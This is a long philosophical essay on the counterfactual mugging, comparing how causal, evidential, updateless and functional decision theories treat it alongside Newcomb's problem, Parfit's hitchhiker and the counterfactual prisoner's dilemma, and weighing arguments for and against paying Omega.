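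Omega also rewards a disposition that it can detect, but it isn't a partner in a cooperative venture and it loses money on payers, so Gauthier's theory applies to it only by analogy. Soares and Fallenstein see a 1994 paper by Gauthier as a forerunner of UDT because he argues there for choosing among whole policies. Yet in his work of the 1990s, Gauthier proposed a test that seems to count against paying: at each step, an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. Someone who helps with a neighbour's harvest after the neighbour has helped with hers can pass this test, because the exchange as a whole benefits her. Someone who pays Omega on tails fails it, because she would be $100 richer if she had never been a payer. On this test, even someone who had planned to pay should refuse once she learns that the coin landed tails.

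Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory evaluates complete strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and tells her to do what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She needs no earlier plan or existing disposition, so she can do this for the first time after Omega has asked for the money. Soares and Fallenstein regard the theory as similar to Dai's procedure, although it doesn't rely on treating the agent as an algorithm. It can take an evidential or a causal form, and the causal form still requires Omega's prediction to depend causally on the agent's strategy.

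Schwarz groups Meacham's theory with FDT and Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". He describes them as recommending the acts that agents who do well are disposed to choose. Whether that means paying Omega depends on which agents you compare. Among people whose coin landed tails, those who refused are $100 richer than those who paid. Payers do better on average only if the comparison also includes people whose coin landed heads, and Meacham includes them by using the beliefs the agent held before she knew the result.

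## How does the case differ from Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker?

In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, a predictor rewards people it expects to accept a loss, as Omega does in the counterfactual mugging. In the first two problems, the person who accepts the loss gets the reward in the same world, but someone who pays Omega on tails gets nothing, because Omega gives the reward only in the heads world.

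### Newcomb's problem, with closed and transparent boxes

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if a predictor, who is right 99 times in 100, expected you to take it alone.

| Your choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
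|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the costly act is leaving the $1,000 behind. If you do that and the predictor foresaw it, you open the closed box a moment later and find $1 million.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes before you choose. In the form that *Functional Decision Theory* takes from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 when you see that both boxes are full. The Arbital article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* shows why the rule has to specify what you see. Someone might take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it isn't. If the predictor tried to reward exactly those people who end up taking one box, it would be wrong about this person whether or not it put in the million.

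Here you can already see the million when you decide, so leaving the $1,000 gains you nothing, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. UDT compares the average payoffs of different ways of responding to a full box. Someone who would leave the $1,000 usually sees a full box and averages $990,010, while someone who would take both usually sees an empty one and averages $11,000. These figures assume that each of them takes the $1,000 when the million is missing. UDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, as does FDT.

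Schwarz calls FDT's advice in this problem "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The advice does mean leaving behind $1,000 that you could take without risking the million in front of you. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would take the $1,000 rarely see a full box.

### The driver in the desert

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, you are dying in the desert. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to withdraw $1,000 when you arrive and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you are there, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you are lying. Being left behind is as bad for you as losing $1 million. Should you pay once you reach the city?

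Being someone who pays saves your life, but by the time you decide whether to pay, the driver has already rescued you. CDT and EDT therefore recommend keeping the money, while UDT recommends paying. The driver can usually foresee your choice, so people who follow CDT or EDT tend to be left in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent-box problem in another setting. The payoffs bear them out. Subtract $1,001,000 from each result with the boxes and you get the hitchhiker's results:

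| What happens | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| You get the million or the ride, and give up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| You get the million or the ride, and keep the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| You get neither | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In both Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, being disposed to give up the $1,000 is worth $979,010 on average. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing influences them, since dying in a desert is easier to picture than missing out on a million dollars, and refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

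That moral reason also makes the hitchhiker an imperfect comparison for the counterfactual mugging. You made no promise to Omega, and on tails it has done you no favour. A fairer comparison would replace the driver with an unfeeling machine whose goal is for you to burn the $1,000 and which will never detect whether you did. The arithmetic stays the same, so anyone who would pay the driver but not burn the money was relying on the promise or on gratitude.

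### What the theories recommend

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, closed box | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

EDT differs from CDT only in the first row, where you don't yet know whether you have the reward.

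The last three rows show the same pattern, so these theories don't distinguish the counterfactual mugging from the hitchhiker, but timeless decision theory does. According to Arbital, it recommends leaving the $1,000 even though it conditions on the full box. An agent using it reasons that if her calculation had returned "take both", the box would have been empty. She can't reason this way about Omega, because if her calculation had returned "refuse", the coin would still have landed tails. MacDermott and colleagues would dispute that the theory recommends leaving the $1,000, since they class every theory that conditions on the full box as recommending both boxes. The disagreement is over whether an agent who sees the million may still imagine the box empty.

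### Demski's distinction

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski sorts such problems by who gains from following the ex ante best policy. In all-upside cases, you gain in the situation you are actually in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction before choosing. In mixed-upside cases, such as the counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves, who you no longer believe exist when you decide. LessWrong contrasts the counterfactual mugging in this respect with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

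One commenter replied that other possible selves gain in both kinds of case. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying once you are in the city does nothing for your present self. Being someone who would pay helped your earlier self in the desert, who didn't yet know whether the driver would take you. On the commenter's view, the difference is whether your act can rule out the world you are in. You would almost certainly not be in the city if you were going to keep the driver's money, but you would still hear Omega's request even if you were going to refuse it.

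The chances of facing each choice bear this out:

| Situation | Chance if you would accept the loss | Chance if you would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| You see both boxes full | 99% | 1% |
| You reach the city | 99% | 1% |
| Omega asks you for $100 | 50% | 50% |

A full box is evidence of what you are going to do, and Arbital describes a way to profit from this. Suppose you have until evening to choose, and you resolve to leave the $1,000 only if the stock market rises that day. If the box is full, the predictor expects a rise, and you can borrow money to bet on it. You can't learn anything like this from Omega's request, because Omega asks whenever the coin lands tails, whatever you are going to answer.

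If the driver never makes mistakes, nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city, so it is unclear what she is predicting about them. Chris Leong discusses this difficulty in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020). His solution is to ask how a person would respond to being told that they are in the city, even if that could never be true of them. Nesov's story doesn't have this difficulty, because someone who would refuse to pay can be told without contradiction that the coin landed tails.

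Demski agreed with the commenter and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. Any commitment rules out some possible worlds. In an all-upside case, the worlds that remain are definitely better, while in a mixed-upside case, committing is a gamble. If the driver predicts perfectly, committing to pay replaces a certain loss of $1 million with a certain loss of $1,000, and no prior could make that a bad exchange. Committing to pay Omega replaces a certain $0 with a chance of losing $100 and a chance of winning $10,000, which is worthwhile only if your prior for heads is high enough.

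This distinction is sharp only when predictors are perfect. A driver who predicts correctly 99 times in 100 will occasionally rescue someone who won't pay and occasionally leave a payer to die. Committing to pay her is then also a gamble, though at odds almost anyone would accept.

Demski thinks a decision theory can easily handle the all-upside cases without recommending payment to Omega, but he doubts that any natural theory would recommend payment without handling the all-upside cases. He suggests that the two kinds of case may need separate methods, with firm guarantees for the all-upside ones and some compromise for the rest. Another commenter objected that this division wouldn't last, because an agent who expected to meet Omega would turn itself into one that pays. Demski later said that he still used the distinction, but that splitting the problem this way hadn't yet achieved much.

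### A version in which both sides pay

Demski also remarked that his test and the commenter's could give different results, as they do in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a problem from 2019. LessWrong credits it to Leong and to a poster called cousin_it, who thought of it independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

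With a perfect predictor, the four possible policies have these results:

| Policy | Tails world | Heads world |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on heads | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The name fits because the person you are on tails and the person you would have been on heads face a prisoner's dilemma, although only one of them ever exists. Each does $100 better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

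Omega asks everyone, so refusing doesn't rule out the world you are in. By the commenter's test, this problem therefore belongs with the counterfactual mugging. But however the coin lands, someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of someone who never pays, so Leong classes it as all-upside.

The second row of the table is Nesov's offer, and the third is the same offer with the sides of the coin swapped. Always paying means accepting both offers, and the $10,000 from one more than covers the $100 lost on the other. Someone who commits to both comes out ahead however the coin lands, but in Nesov's story she gets only one of the offers, so she is still gambling.

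### Does it support paying in the original case?

Many people refuse to pay Omega because they think that once you know the coin landed tails, you should consider only worlds where it did. Leong thinks the symmetric version refutes this principle. He says people who follow it refuse whichever way the coin lands and get nothing, while people who choose a policy without regard to the result always get $9,900. Cousin_it added that he couldn't think of a case in which ignoring your counterfactual selves was certain to pay better. There can't be one if the payoffs depend only on what the agent would do in each situation, because a policy that paid more on every result would also have a higher expected value, and an agent who maximizes expected value over policies would already have chosen it.

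But it is possible to follow the principle and still get the $9,900. A commenter under *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that EDT can recommend paying, provided that your answer on one side is good enough evidence of what your answer would be on the other. Suppose you know that the coin landed tails. You still don't know whether Omega predicted that you would pay on heads, and here $10,000 depends on it. Let *a* be the probability that it did, given that you pay now, and *b* the same probability given that you refuse. Then

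V(pay) = *a* × $10,000 − $100

V(refuse) = *b* × $10,000

Paying is better if *a* is more than one percentage point higher than *b*, as it will be for anyone who reasons similarly whichever way the coin lands. CDT recommends refusing, because paying now doesn't cause the prediction, so *a* and *b* are equal. Leong accepted the point about EDT and said he should perhaps have specified more carefully what he was comparing.

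An agent who follows EDT pays in the symmetric version without giving the heads world any weight, which weakens the argument considerably. She still refuses in Nesov's case, where Omega's prediction can't bring her any money on tails. Another critic made the same reply in terms of FDT's logical connections, arguing that your answer in the symmetric version determines what Omega gives you in the actual world, so you can pay without caring about a counterfactual self. Leong conceded that paying in the symmetric version doesn't commit you to paying in the original, but maintained that it still undermines the rule of looking only at your own branch.

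Another reply is that you should refuse on the side that came up and be disposed to pay on the other. If the coin lands tails, this is the third row of the table, and you get $10,000 without paying anything. But if it lands heads, the same reasoning would lead you to refuse on heads and be disposed to pay on tails. Someone who reasons this way never pays, and Omega can see that. You therefore benefit from choosing policies only if you choose the same one whichever result you hear.

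Leong answered his critics with a version in which Omega asks for $200 on tails but still $100 on heads. Knowing that you would pay $100 on heads then no longer guarantees that you would pay $200 on tails, so he suspects that you would have to consider whole strategies after all.

The change is probably too small to matter. EDT now recommends paying on tails if *a* is more than two percentage points higher than *b*, and few people who would pay $100 for $10,000 would refuse to pay $200. A larger difference between the two payments would serve his purpose better. If Omega asks for $9,000 on tails, *a* has to exceed *b* by more than 90 percentage points, and many agents will refuse. An agent who knows on heads that she would have refused on tails has nothing to gain by paying $100, so she refuses there too and gets nothing either way. Someone who chose to pay either way would have $1,000 on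 tails and $9,900 on heads.

The unequal version thus gives a good reason to evaluate policies instead of single acts. Leong thinks that once you do, the coin's even odds make paying the natural choice in the original case. But you could evaluate policies and accept a loss only when the policy leaves you better off than refusing however the coin lands. Under that rule, you would pay on both sides of Leong's games, equal or unequal, and you would pay a driver who never makes mistakes. The rule gives you no reason to pay Nesov's Omega, because on tails the policy of paying leaves you $100 worse off.

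## If you never committed, do you have a reason to pay?

Nearly everyone agrees that you should commit to paying Omega if you get the chance, but it doesn't follow that you should pay if you never got one. Chris Leong raised this problem in December 2019, in a question to LessWrong users who would pay. He leaned towards paying too, and he accepted that anyone who knew of the deal in time would have committed. But the person in Nesov's story didn't know and didn't commit, so Leong asked why she should now behave as if she had.

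A step that would have been sensible earlier can be pointless now. If a household forgot to insure its house last year and there was no fire, it has no reason to send the insurer last year's premium today.

Leong contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where someone who acts as if she had committed to taking one box will usually find a million dollars in it. In a counterfactual mugging, acting as if she had committed to paying Omega leaves her $100 poorer. Yudkowsky's advice about Newcomb's problem was to care about winning rather than any particular way of reasoning, and Leong thought that in the mugging this advice favours keeping the money. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* credits Nesov with a similar observation.

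Leong also considered a way to justify paying without settling the question. He wrote that even a 1 in 50 chance that the case for refusing is mistaken would be enough. This figure fits Nesov's stakes. If paying is worth $4,950 when that case is mistaken and costs $100 when it is sound, the expected gain is $99 and the expected loss is $98. This calculation assumes that you can weigh a gain that counts under only one theory against a loss that counts under both. Leong thought this was good advice for real life, but it doesn't explain what the mistake might be.

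### Would you endorse your own refusal?

The argument from reflective consistency starts from how an agent would want to decide in future:

1. An agent who expects offers like Omega's, and who can change how she makes decisions, will turn herself into someone who pays.
2. If the followers of a theory would choose to replace it, it isn't the right theory of rational choice.
3. Therefore a theory that recommends refusing isn't the right one, and you should pay.

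One person who replied to Leong defended this argument. Someone choosing a decision theory can judge the options by the beliefs she will hold when she makes each choice, or by the beliefs she holds now. By the first standard, a follower of EDT will choose EDT again. By the second, a follower of either CDT or EDT will switch to UDT, and she won't want to switch back when Omega asks for the money.

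The respondent compared this with a trip to the shops. You might set out for a shop and turn back on learning that it is closed, but you never planned to go even if it was closed. More strangely, a follower of CDT wants her future self to pay Omega if the coin lands tails, then refuses when it does.

Leong accepted this argument for future offers, but he was asking about an offer that Omega had already set up, where the argument is much weaker. Nesov's Omega never returns, so if no other predictor is coming, someone who has just heard "tails" would lose $100 and gain nothing by becoming a payer. She can therefore refuse and still be content with how she makes decisions. She would have wanted to change that only earlier, before she had heard of Omega.

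The respondent conceded that an agent has to learn how to decide, and may turn down a few such offers before settling on a policy of paying. On this view, she can respond to any single offer more or less as she likes, as long as she doesn't refuse forever. Leong said this sounded a lot like admitting that it is reasonable not to pay.

The respondent also replied that people discussing Omega are thinking ahead, since for them the coin could still land either way, and that decision theory exists to guide later choices. Leong objected that this builds the conclusion into the definition of decision theory. He seems right about the person in Nesov's story, who has had no chance to think ahead. The reply better fits people who read about Omega before they meet it.

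*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that you commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to, in any situation, including ones you haven't thought of. If Omega then turns up, you pay out of loyalty to your past self. You can admit that paying is irrational and do it anyway, much as people get up early because they told themselves to the night before.

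Some sceptics will find this easier to accept, probably because it doesn't require arguing that paying is the rational act. But it treats the unprepared person as if she had already committed. Leong's question was about someone who first considers the matter after the coin has landed tails, and so has no past commitment to be loyal to.

### Being someone who pays

Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* offered an argument about character instead:

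1. You want to be someone who would pay Omega, because such people risk $100 for an even chance of $10,000.
2. You are such a person only if you pay when Omega asks.
3. Therefore you should pay when it asks.

One writer said that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X." Another wondered how much of this depends on human habits and how much is true by definition.

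If character is a matter of habit, paying today makes you more likely to pay next time, but Nesov stipulates that there is no next time. If it is a matter of definition, refusing shows that you never were a payer. Being a payer was worth $4,950 before the toss, but after tails it is worth −$100, so it is no longer clear why you should want to be one. The first premise is true before you learn how the coin landed, but you have to decide whether to pay afterward.

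Critics of FDT object more broadly that a disposition can be useful even though the act it leads to is irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT again recommends refusing, since an accurate blackmailer rarely threatens people who are disposed to refuse. Schwarz agrees that it helps to be known as someone who refuses. But he thinks you would be insane not to pay once you have received the demand, because avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

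Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. An engineer building such an agent would have a reason to make it follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't think this shows FDT's advice is correct. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the blackmail case from premises the other would accept.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) puts the distinction in terms familiar from ethics. You can evaluate characters, rules and dispositions as well as acts, and the results may differ. In chess, you win by checkmating the other king, but a good player does this by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything separately, a view he calls global CDT. It can then be right to be the sort of person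 who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas but wrong to cooperate in a particular one. He describes such cooperation as an irrational act that results from a rational disposition.

If Omega never errs, nobody can have the disposition to pay on tails without also paying on tails. MacAskill can accept this and still say that payers act irrationally when the coin lands tails but were right to become payers. But they would need to have become payers before learning the result. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* points out that once you know the coin landed tails, global CDT ignores the heads world even when it evaluates dispositions. By that standard, someone who first hears of Omega after the coin lands tails has no reason to pay or to become a payer.

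Another critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), gives a gruesome example. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if she expects that, thirty years after waking, you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Being disposed to do it is very useful, since otherwise you would almost certainly never wake. But thirty years later you are already awake, and cutting off your leg would be senseless. You are awake because of your disposition, just as the hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays. Someone who pays Omega on tails has received nothing. If you have no reason to cut off your leg even though the disposition woke you, it is hard to see how usefulness alone could give you a reason to pay Omega.

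The opposite view has defenders. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection on the subject, reports that most contributors apply rationality primarily to choices, while Chrisoula Andreou and Preston Greene explore applying it first to dispositions. If dispositions come first, an act might count as rational because a rational disposition produced it, and the character argument can succeed. You would still need a reason to judge the disposition by what you believed before the toss.

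Schwarz suggests that another way to get agents who turn down blackmailers is to change what they care about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if she follows CDT. Similarly, someone who follows CDT will pay Omega if she would feel more than $100 worth of shame at refusing. Real people may well have feelings like these, which could explain why some of them say they would pay. But this gives no reason to pay to someone who wouldn't feel the shame.

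### Do payers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares put the most weight on success. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they write that the argument from utility gives their arguments from precommitment and from the value of information "their teeth". Applied to Omega, it looks like this:

1. Agents who pay Omega do better on average than agents who refuse.
2. The right theory of rational choice is the one whose followers do best.
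3. Therefore the right theory recommends paying.

Suppose Omega makes its offer to 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers and tosses a separate coin for each person. On average, the payers gain $4.95 million as a group, while the refusers gain nothing. But among those whose coin lands tails, each refuser ends up $100 better off than each payer. Nesov's story also involves only one person, who already knows how her coin landed.

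Leong thought the argument was circular. It is meant to show that you should take the heads world into account when you decide. Its evidence is that people who do so have a higher average payoff, but the heads world raises that average only if you have already agreed to count it.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that parents would be delighted to hear that their daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want out of life. MacAskill replies that this depends on what the parents know. If they don't know what is in Newcomb's closed box, they might hope she takes only that box, but if they do know, they would hope she follows CDT and takes both. The same applies to Omega's offer. Parents who know only that Omega is coming should hope their daughter would pay, but if they have seen the coin land tails, they should hope she wouldn't.

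MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they mean by success. Sometimes they mean how much utility an agent gets over her life, sometimes the average she would get if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes what she would get in other possible worlds. Demski offered a single definition, by which the successful agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility under the problem's prior.

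MacAskill found this unconvincing. Suppose your prior was that you'd prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thought Demski's standard would still have you choose avocado. Demski replied that it wouldn't, because a policy can depend on what you learn. "Take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the prior than "take avocado regardless". This answers the sandwich example, because judging policies by the prior doesn't mean ignoring evidence.

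Demski added that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of getting agents into it, and that agents should be evaluated on how they handle the whole procedure. In counterfactual mugging, that procedure includes a fair coin toss and Omega's prediction, so agents who pay do better on average. Schwarz prefers to test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came about, though he admits he can't prove this is the better test. His test would start with the agent facing Omega after the coin has landed tails, when agents who refuse do better.

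Limiting the contest to fair problems runs into a similar disagreement. Success can't be the only test of a decision theory if the surroundings are hostile enough. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. One commenter objected that such cases prove nothing, because you could invent a similar law against any theory, and that FDT wins when the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. By that standard, Omega's offer is fair whether you take it to begin with the toss or with the request for $100, but payers do better on the first reading and refusers on the second.

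Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a closer connection between rationality and success. But he doesn't think the riches of EDT's followers in Newcomb's problem vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. The counterfactual mugging could be a case where they fail, since EDT recommends refusing to pay after tails. But refusing is a failure only if you measure success from before the toss. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, had noted that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the time at which they decide. A defender of paying has to deny that this time is special, and the payers' average doesn't show that it isn't.

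### What certainty requires

Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. After Omega has spoken, you are certain that paying leaves you with −$100 and refusing with $0, so the principle requires you to refuse. Anyone who recommends paying has to reject the principle.

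He illustrates the downside of rejecting it with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, wrote a note explaining that she expected you to take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

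FDT recommends taking the left box. Even if you count your death as a loss of $1 trillion, someone disposed to take the left box loses a trillionth of a dollar on average, while someone disposed to take the right box loses $100 almost every time. Demski accepts the recommendation because it is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill thinks it is worse than the worst advice that either CDT or EDT gives.

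Some defenders of FDT have a further reply, which a reader put to Schwarz in the comments on his post. If you are disposed to refuse blackmail, you will almost never face it, so the person facing the demand may be a hypothetical version of you, and your choice helps determine whether that person is real. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Even if the defenders' reply works for blackmail and for the bomb, which someone who takes the left box would almost never see, it can't help with Omega, because people who refuse to pay hear the request just as often as people who pay.

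You can pay Omega and still avoid the bomb. You could reasonably reject the numbers in the bomb case, either because you doubt that anyone could know a predictor's error rate to be so small, or because you think saving $100 isn't worth any risk of burning to death. But if you accept the numbers and judge policies only by their prior expected value, you have to take the left box. If you avoid the bomb because you can see it, you need to explain why seeing that the coin landed tails shouldn't count in the same way against paying.

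### Paying not to hear the result

The argument from the value of information tries to show that there is something wrong with the refuser before she refuses:

1. A rational agent would never pay to avoid free information.
2. Someone who refuses after hearing "tails" would pay to answer Omega without hearing how the coin landed.
3. Therefore it isn't rational to refuse after hearing "tails".

Suppose you can wear earplugs so that you don't hear how the coin landed until you have told Omega whether it may take $100 on tails. If you follow EDT, you will say yes, because agreeing is strong evidence that Omega predicted you would pay, and heads is still possible. Agreeing has an expected value of $4,950. Without the earplugs, you would refuse on hearing "tails", Omega would foresee it, and you would get nothing. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 for the earplugs, which seems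 odd.

The sum is larger with Newcomb's boxes. A follower of EDT averages $979,000 more when the box that may hold the million is closed than when it is transparent, so she should pay up to that much for a blindfold.

This form of the argument doesn't work against CDT. Omega has already made its prediction by the time you answer, so a follower of CDT would refuse with or without the earplugs and has no reason to buy them.

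Even an EDT agent can have a good reason to pay to avoid information. Ann and Ben, the two farmers who wanted to insure each other, weren't irrational to want the forecaster kept quiet. Omega's news likewise hurts someone who would refuse to pay on hearing "tails", because Omega gives her no prize on heads if it predicts that refusal.

A defender of UDT can answer that her agent doesn't need earplugs, because the agent gives the same reply whatever it hears. That is a real advantage, but it is measured in expected utility before the toss, so this argument depends on the argument from success. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less say so when they write that if agents needed to bind or blind themselves to get more utility, they would plausibly endorse those practices. Earplugs are also too late for someone who has already heard "tails".

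### Bob's losing ticket

The lottery story from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggests that most people already accept making a payment much like the one Omega asks for. Your friend Bob bought you one of the last two tickets, it lost, and he wants his $100 back. If you would also have repaid him out of any winnings, his purchase gave you an even chance of gaining $9,900 or losing $100, which is worth $4,900 on average. Committing to pay Omega is worth $4,950, because Omega takes nothing on heads. One commenter was happy to repay Bob because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and another called the two cases exactly analogous.

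But Bob is $100 out of pocket because he tried to help you. You had also used this lottery to teach your children that the remaining tickets become better value as the losing ones are eliminated. If Bob knew that, he had good reason to think you would have asked him to buy one. The fact that you would have agreed matters here, even though you never did agree, because Bob spent his own money relying on it, whereas Omega has spent nothing on your behalf.

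Suppose Bob is emigrating tonight, you will never hear from him again, and nobody will know whether you repaid him. Repaying him would no longer maintain a friendship or encourage future favours. Most people would probably still feel that they owed him the money, so the ongoing relationship can't be the whole explanation.

In another version of the story, Bob is still your friend but you owe him nothing. The company gave him the ticket free, and it lost. He asks you for $100 anyway, explaining that he would have given you the $10,000 if it had won, but only because he could tell that you would pay him if it lost. Bob now has the same claim on you as Omega, and his request sounds cheeky. The intuition that you should pay in the original story therefore seems to come mostly from the debt, so it is poor support for paying Omega.

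The person who defended paying in reply to Leong tried a case with higher stakes. A friend would risk great harm to save your life, because he trusts you to do the same for him, and you can now save his life by sacrificing your hand. The respondent called this a good deal, since it could have been your life at risk. Many people would agree, but this sacrifice saves an actual friend. Leong had asked about a version with no friend to save, in which you lose your hand after tails because Omega would have saved your life on heads. He expected keeping the hand to be very tempting. Before the toss, most people would accept an even chance of losing a hand for an even chance of having their life saved, so the calculation that favours paying the $100 also favours giving up the hand. Someone who would pay but keep the hand must have some other reason for paying, perhaps only that $100 is not much to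 lose.

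## Does the trade make sense if the other world is not real?

The trade makes sense for an agent who still cares about the heads world after the coin has landed tails. An agent who cares only about the actual world can coherently refuse to pay. Caring about the heads world may seem more or less strange, depending on what you take that world to be.

### Three ways to read the heads world

The heads world might be real. David Lewis defended modal realism, the view that every possible world exists just as ours does. On this view, people in each world use "actual" to refer to their own world, just as they use "here" to refer to their own location. Less extravagantly, the heads world could be a branch in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On either view, somebody very like you exists in the heads world, and paying resembles giving up $100 so that a distant twin can have $10,000.

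Price (2006), in *Decision-based Probabilities in the Everett Interpretation*, discusses David Deutsch's argument that a rational agent who believes in the branches should, under reasonable assumptions, set her credences by the Born rule, the standard quantum formula for probabilities. Critics object that probability makes no sense if every result occurs. If Deutsch is right, a fair quantum coin gives the two branches equal weight, and the $4,950 becomes an average over people who all exist. An EDT agent who cares equally about her counterpart will then pay even after seeing tails, because paying is good evidence that her counterpart got the prize. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on the other branch.

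Modal realism gives less support to paying. If every possible world exists, someone like you already wins the prize in some worlds where the coin lands heads and misses out in others, so your choice can't increase the number of winners.

You might instead see the heads world as a possibility that the coin toss has ruled out. In that case nobody receives the $10,000, and the $4,950 is only what the policy was worth in expectation before the toss. Paying is like settling a lost bet that you never placed. It achieves nothing except keeping to a policy you would once have chosen, so the case for paying has to come from arguments about consistency.

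An agent might accept that the heads world is unreal and still care about it. People have preferences about what would have happened. For example, someone may want it to be true that she would have jumped into a river to save a child, even if no child ever falls in. An agent with preferences like this can want it to be true that she would have been $10,000 richer on heads, and paying the $100 gets her something she wants. This preference is odd, but expected utility theory doesn't restrict what an agent may value.

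Nesov's postscript makes the coin deterministic to exclude the quantum branches, but this even makes those branches a reason to refuse. Suppose the coin lands heads in only 0.1 per cent of branches by weight. Averaged over all branches, a policy of paying wins $10 and loses $99.90, even though your prior for heads was one half.

The postscript doesn't strictly rule out modal realism. A deterministic coin could still have landed heads if the past had been different, and Lewis holds that the world where it did exists too. But *Counterfactual Mugging* asks about a payment that brings "only counterfactual benefit", so Nesov evidently wanted a case in which nobody real gets the prize.

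### A bargain between worlds

Later in 2009, in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009), Nesov and Dai discussed whether possible worlds can trade with each other. The axiom in the title is part of standard expected utility theory. If you prefer A to B, it requires you to prefer a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. So what happens in the worlds where you get C shouldn't affect your choice between A and B. Dai asks why it should, "if only one possible world is actual?"

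He thought the axiom might fail for indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about where or when in the world you are. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. You can't assign a value to "I get vaccine A" on its own, because its value depends on which vaccine the other person, who is also real, got.

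Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, since possible worlds can trade, and that the axiom is only an approximation. This probably goes too far. You can keep the axiom and still recommend paying Omega if you compare whole policies, as the $4,950 calculation does. This does mean giving up the habit of judging your act on tails by its results on tails alone.

Yudkowsky had argued that two agents who know each other's source code should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Dai reasoned that adopting a shared set of preferences is a form of cooperation, so two such agents should do that too, as should agents in different possible worlds if they can identify each other. Dai concluded that repeating this would lead all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds to act on one compromise between their preferences.

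Nesov agreed that this follows, but said that nobody's own preferences have to change. You can describe the same agents as many individuals who cooperate or as one merged agent. He required only that the bargain among all the agents improve on any bargain a smaller group could make. Dai compared this to the core in cooperative game theory, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by acting alone. Dai also asked for a rule that takes the agents' preferences, probabilities and resources and produces the compromise, and wondered whether it had to be obvious enough for everyone to adopt without discussion. Nesov suggested that bargaining power would come from how much each agent controls and how likely it was to exist, but he hadn't worked out a rule.

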